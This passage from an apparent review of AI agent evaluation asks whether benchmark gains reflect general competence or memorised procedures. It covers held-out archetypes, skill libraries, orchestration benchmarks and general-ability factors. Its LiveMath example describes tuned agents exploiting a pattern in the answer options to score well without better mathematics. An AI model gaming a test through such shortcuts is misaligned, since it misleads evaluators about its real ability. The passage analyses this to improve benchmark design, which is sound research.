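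**New data in an old template** is the easiest defence, since a program can generate any number of invoice tasks with different amounts. As the credit note example shows, it detects recalled answers but not learned procedures. Results on LiveMath show how misleading it can be. In 21 of the 35 questions used for tuning, one option states that another option is right but that a stronger result can be proved, and the option making this statement is always the correct answer. All three tuning methods that Ding and colleagues tested found this pattern. On new questions from the same source, one tuned agent correctly answered all 53 that had such an option, but only 22 of the 71 others. It scored well above the original harness on unseen questions, but hardly any of the improvement came from better mathematics.

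**Holding out whole archetypes** is the strongest of these defences. If developers have tuned an agent only on reports and reconciliations, its performance on approvals should show whether the tuning carries over. But the agent may have encountered approvals outside the benchmark, which designers can't control. In the ALFWorld experiment, Ding and colleagues withheld several task types and several rooms from tuning, and the rewritten harnesses still scored almost perfectly on them. ALFWorld is well known, and they suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 already had enough information about it to write rules for tasks it hadn't been shown.

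### Lessons learned on some tasks and used on others

In a second experiment with NIBench, their brain-imaging benchmark, Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents can learn something reusable from experience, without retraining the underlying model. They divided the 56 tasks into two halves with a similar mix of difficulty, scan types and software. An agent worked through one half, and a model turned the records of its runs into a library of written skills, which the agent could read on its next attempt. They repeated this for up to three rounds, kept the library that gave the best score on these practice tasks, and tested it on the other half.

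To keep answers out of the libraries, they had each one written by a model that never saw the reference results. They also gave each library to another model without any data or tools, and discarded any library that let this model pass a task the model couldn't otherwise pass.

Scores on the 28 practice tasks rose by 0.071 to 0.250 in all five models tested. On the 28 unseen tasks, the change ranged from −0.024 to +0.131.

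| Model | Practice tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.250 | −0.024 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | +0.196 | +0.030 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +0.161 | +0.012 |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss, gained 0.131 and 0.117 on the unseen tasks. By the third round, those gains had shrunk to 0.095 and about 0.010.

The results suggest that most of the lessons were specific to the practice tasks. However, part of the contrast is an artefact of choosing the library by its practice score, which favours libraries that were lucky on those tasks. Each comparison also uses only a single run, and a fall of 0.024 over 28 tasks is equivalent to less than one task.

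GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.452 on the unseen tasks when it used the library that GPT-5.6 Sol had written, compared with 0.363 when it used its own. The same library had not helped GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks. The library must have contained some general advice, but GPT-5.6 Sol probably didn't need it, since it already scored 0.821 without the library. A flat score on new tasks can therefore mean either that an agent learned nothing general or that it had little left to learn.

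The two halves were matched, so the unseen tasks were of familiar kinds. The experiment doesn't test whether lessons carry over to a new archetype, which is presumably harder.

### Orchestration as a general competence

Orchestration means choosing, ordering and connecting tool calls and subtasks so that they add up to a finished piece of work. One hypothesis is that agents have a general competence at this, separate from their skill at the individual steps. It makes three predictions:

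1. Success carries across archetypes. An agent that is good at reports is also good at reconciliations, beyond what shared subject matter would explain.
2. Success survives changed conditions, such as a failed tool, a longer list or a different layout.
3. Success differs between agents in ways that their skill at single steps doesn't explain.

**Changed conditions.** The largest test of the second prediction is *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the automation company Workato. It contains 650 office procedures, each written from a real automated workflow, and 3,220 variants that change the inputs, the branch taken, the number of repetitions or the errors that occur. In one condition, the agent chooses each tool call after seeing the previous result. In the other, it has to write the whole workflow before it sees any inputs, and the same workflow then runs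 on every variant.

Writing the workflow in advance is a purer test of orchestration than working step by step, because the agent can't see the result of one step before choosing the next. It is also harder. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, scored 59.9% this way and about 8.5 points more when it worked step by step. Half of this score measures agreement with a reference run, including the choice and order of tools, so some legitimate alternatives lose points. When only the effects and final output had to be right, the model's workflows succeeded on 32.3% of variants.

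Liu and colleagues let eight models revise their workflows after seeing how they ran on two variants of each procedure. Scores on the other variants rose by 6.13 points on average, almost as much as when the models saw every variant (6.18). The revisions had therefore improved the workflows in general rather than patching them for particular inputs. But every variant keeps the same procedure, so this is evidence that the improvements carry over to changed conditions, not to new archetypes.

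In a separate experiment, training five models on 3,000 other workflows raised their scores on the 650 procedures by an average of 12.18 points. Much of this apparent gain in general skill is the ability to write a workflow that runs at all. Runs that can't be scored count as zero, and training cut their share from 43.9% to 17.1% for Qwen3.8-27B. Among the runs that could be scored, the model's accuracy was about 51% both before and after training. The other four models changed by between about −5 and +9 points on this measure. Similarly, 93% of the gain from revision in three models came from repairing initially invalid workflows, which usually had a wrong argument or a bad reference to an earlier step. Orchestration includes connecting steps correctly, but not learning a company's notation for it.

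Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, show how narrow a learned procedure can be. They trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on four-step workflows that transform tables. It then completed 20 of 20 new four-step workflows, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. Its main difficulty was finding the relevant table among many. When the researchers hid the contents of every table that the next step didn't need, it completed 18 of 20 sixteen-step workflows.

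Models trained with the irrelevant tables hidden completed all 50 test workflows when those tables stayed hidden, but none of the same 50 when they were visible. These were small models in an artificial setting, and a comparable experiment with a larger model in simulated science tasks didn't show the same failure.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept a calculation fixed and changed its subject. One Claude agent first worked through it as a chain of arithmetic steps into which the researchers had introduced five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each. They then presented it as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

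| Fault | Success, arithmetic | Success, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An unclear handover | 30% | 40% |
| Corrupted data, conflicting results or a premature action | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the order of the faults stayed the same. The fall from 100% to 70% is at least as interesting, because chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop and no step of the calculation had changed. If orchestration were a skill independent of subject matter, the new wording shouldn't have mattered so much. The three zeros are less informative, because a wrong value early in such a chain almost inevitably spoils the result.

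The benchmark's other main test has only 26 cases, in which a model must decide how to handle a request, for instance by calling a tool or splitting the work up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all of them right, but a simple program that compares the words of the request with sample descriptions scored 92%. Because word matching nearly solves the test, a high score is weak evidence of orchestration ability. The researchers present these experiments as small probes of particular mechanisms.

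Nie and colleagues' data also allow a rough check of the third prediction. They measured how often models with no training on these workflows chose the right next step when all earlier steps were correct. If the first four steps were right and any later mistake ended the run, the chance of finishing a sixteen-step workflow would be this per-step accuracy raised to the power of 12.

| Model | Accuracy at steps 5 to 16 | Expected completion if mistakes were final | Actual completion |
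|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 0.1% | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.1% | 9% | 16 of 20 |

The software rejected wrong calls and let the agent try again, up to 32 calls in all. The larger model evidently recovered from most of its errors, while the smaller one seems to have repeated them. If each of the smaller model's attempts had had an independent 55.8% chance of success, it would have finished about 80% of the workflows. The models therefore differ in their ability to recover from errors, which single-step accuracy doesn't capture. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because each model was tested on just 20 workflows and errors do no harm in this environment.

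### One general ability, or the harness

A simpler explanation of broad success is that some models are better at nearly everything. *One Capability or Many* (2026) finds that a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' scores on a range of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and that each benchmark correlates strongly with this factor.

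These results fit the first prediction, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They are evidence against a separate competence at orchestration, because tests without orchestration seem to measure much the same thing. *PACE* (2026) concludes that questions that cost little to run should in principle predict the results of agent benchmarks that cost a lot. For example, SWE-bench requires planning, writing code and checking it, and simpler tests cover all three.

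A correlation across models doesn't show that one ability produces all the scores. Newer and larger models have had more training of every kind, so unrelated skills would rise together. They may also have memorised more benchmarks. The choice of tasks can strengthen the correlation too. When Li and colleagues selected the 105 tasks for *Claw-Eval-Live*, they favoured those on which pilot models ranked in an order fixed beforehand, so a task on which a usually weaker model came out ahead was less likely to be included.

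Results in *Claw-Eval-Live* vary widely across kinds of work. Every model passed at least 72% of the tasks that involve repairing files and software on a single machine, but none passed more than 22% of the nine human-resources tasks. A model with general ability can still show such gaps if some kinds of work are harder. Because there are only nine human-resources tasks, faulty grading could also explain the gap, especially as all 13 models failed 27 of the benchmark's 105 tasks.

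The harness is the other rival explanation, and its effect depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found no lasting gain on Terminal-Bench but a very large one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 on ARC-AGI-3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

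*Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates one value for each model's ability and another for each harness, using Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for 112 combinations of 38 models with various harnesses. The model values correlate at 0.974 with those estimated from runs in which every model used the same harness, so on this benchmark the harness doesn't explain why some models do better than others. Some of this correlation is expected, because the full data includes the runs with the common harness and each model was run with only about three harnesses on average.

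Researchers could compare these explanations by running many combinations of model and harness on two archetypes, A and B, along with tests of the individual steps and a general test without tools. They would then fit

score on B = a + b × (single steps) + c × (general test) + d × (score on A)

If orchestration is a separate competence, d should be positive even when the harness is held constant, because success on A then provides information that the other tests don't. If one general ability explains everything, d should be close to zero, apart from the effect of errors in measuring that ability. Archetypes A and B would have to use different subject matter and tools, because shared knowledge could also make d positive. None of the studies above includes all of these measurements. They establish that models differ in broad ability, but the evidence for a distinct orchestration skill is only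 suggestive.

### Whether more archetypes are enough

Adding archetypes makes memorisation harder, because a developer needs a separate template for each one. But any published list of archetypes is finite, so a developer can still train on all of them. Success on archetypes that designers hold back is therefore better evidence of general competence than success on published ones. Within both groups, it is also useful to change tasks so that the usual procedure no longer works.

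Designers also should not try to rule out every learned procedure. Bookkeepers apply last month's method to this month's invoices, and that isn't cheating. An agent that reliably totals any ordinary set of invoices by a learned procedure can do that job, and a firm that wants only this has no reason to care how the agent acquired the procedure. Even the 503-line program would work well in a household that contained only the objects on its list.

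Memorising a procedure becomes a problem when people use a score to support a wider claim than the procedure covers. A competent bookkeeper knows what the steps are for, so when a credit note means the usual method no longer gives what the firm owes, the bookkeeper notices and either adapts the method or asks. Designers can test for this by mixing ordinary tasks with unmarked ones in which the standard steps give a wrong answer. An agent that passes both kinds has something more useful than a memorised routine, even if it learned every step from examples.
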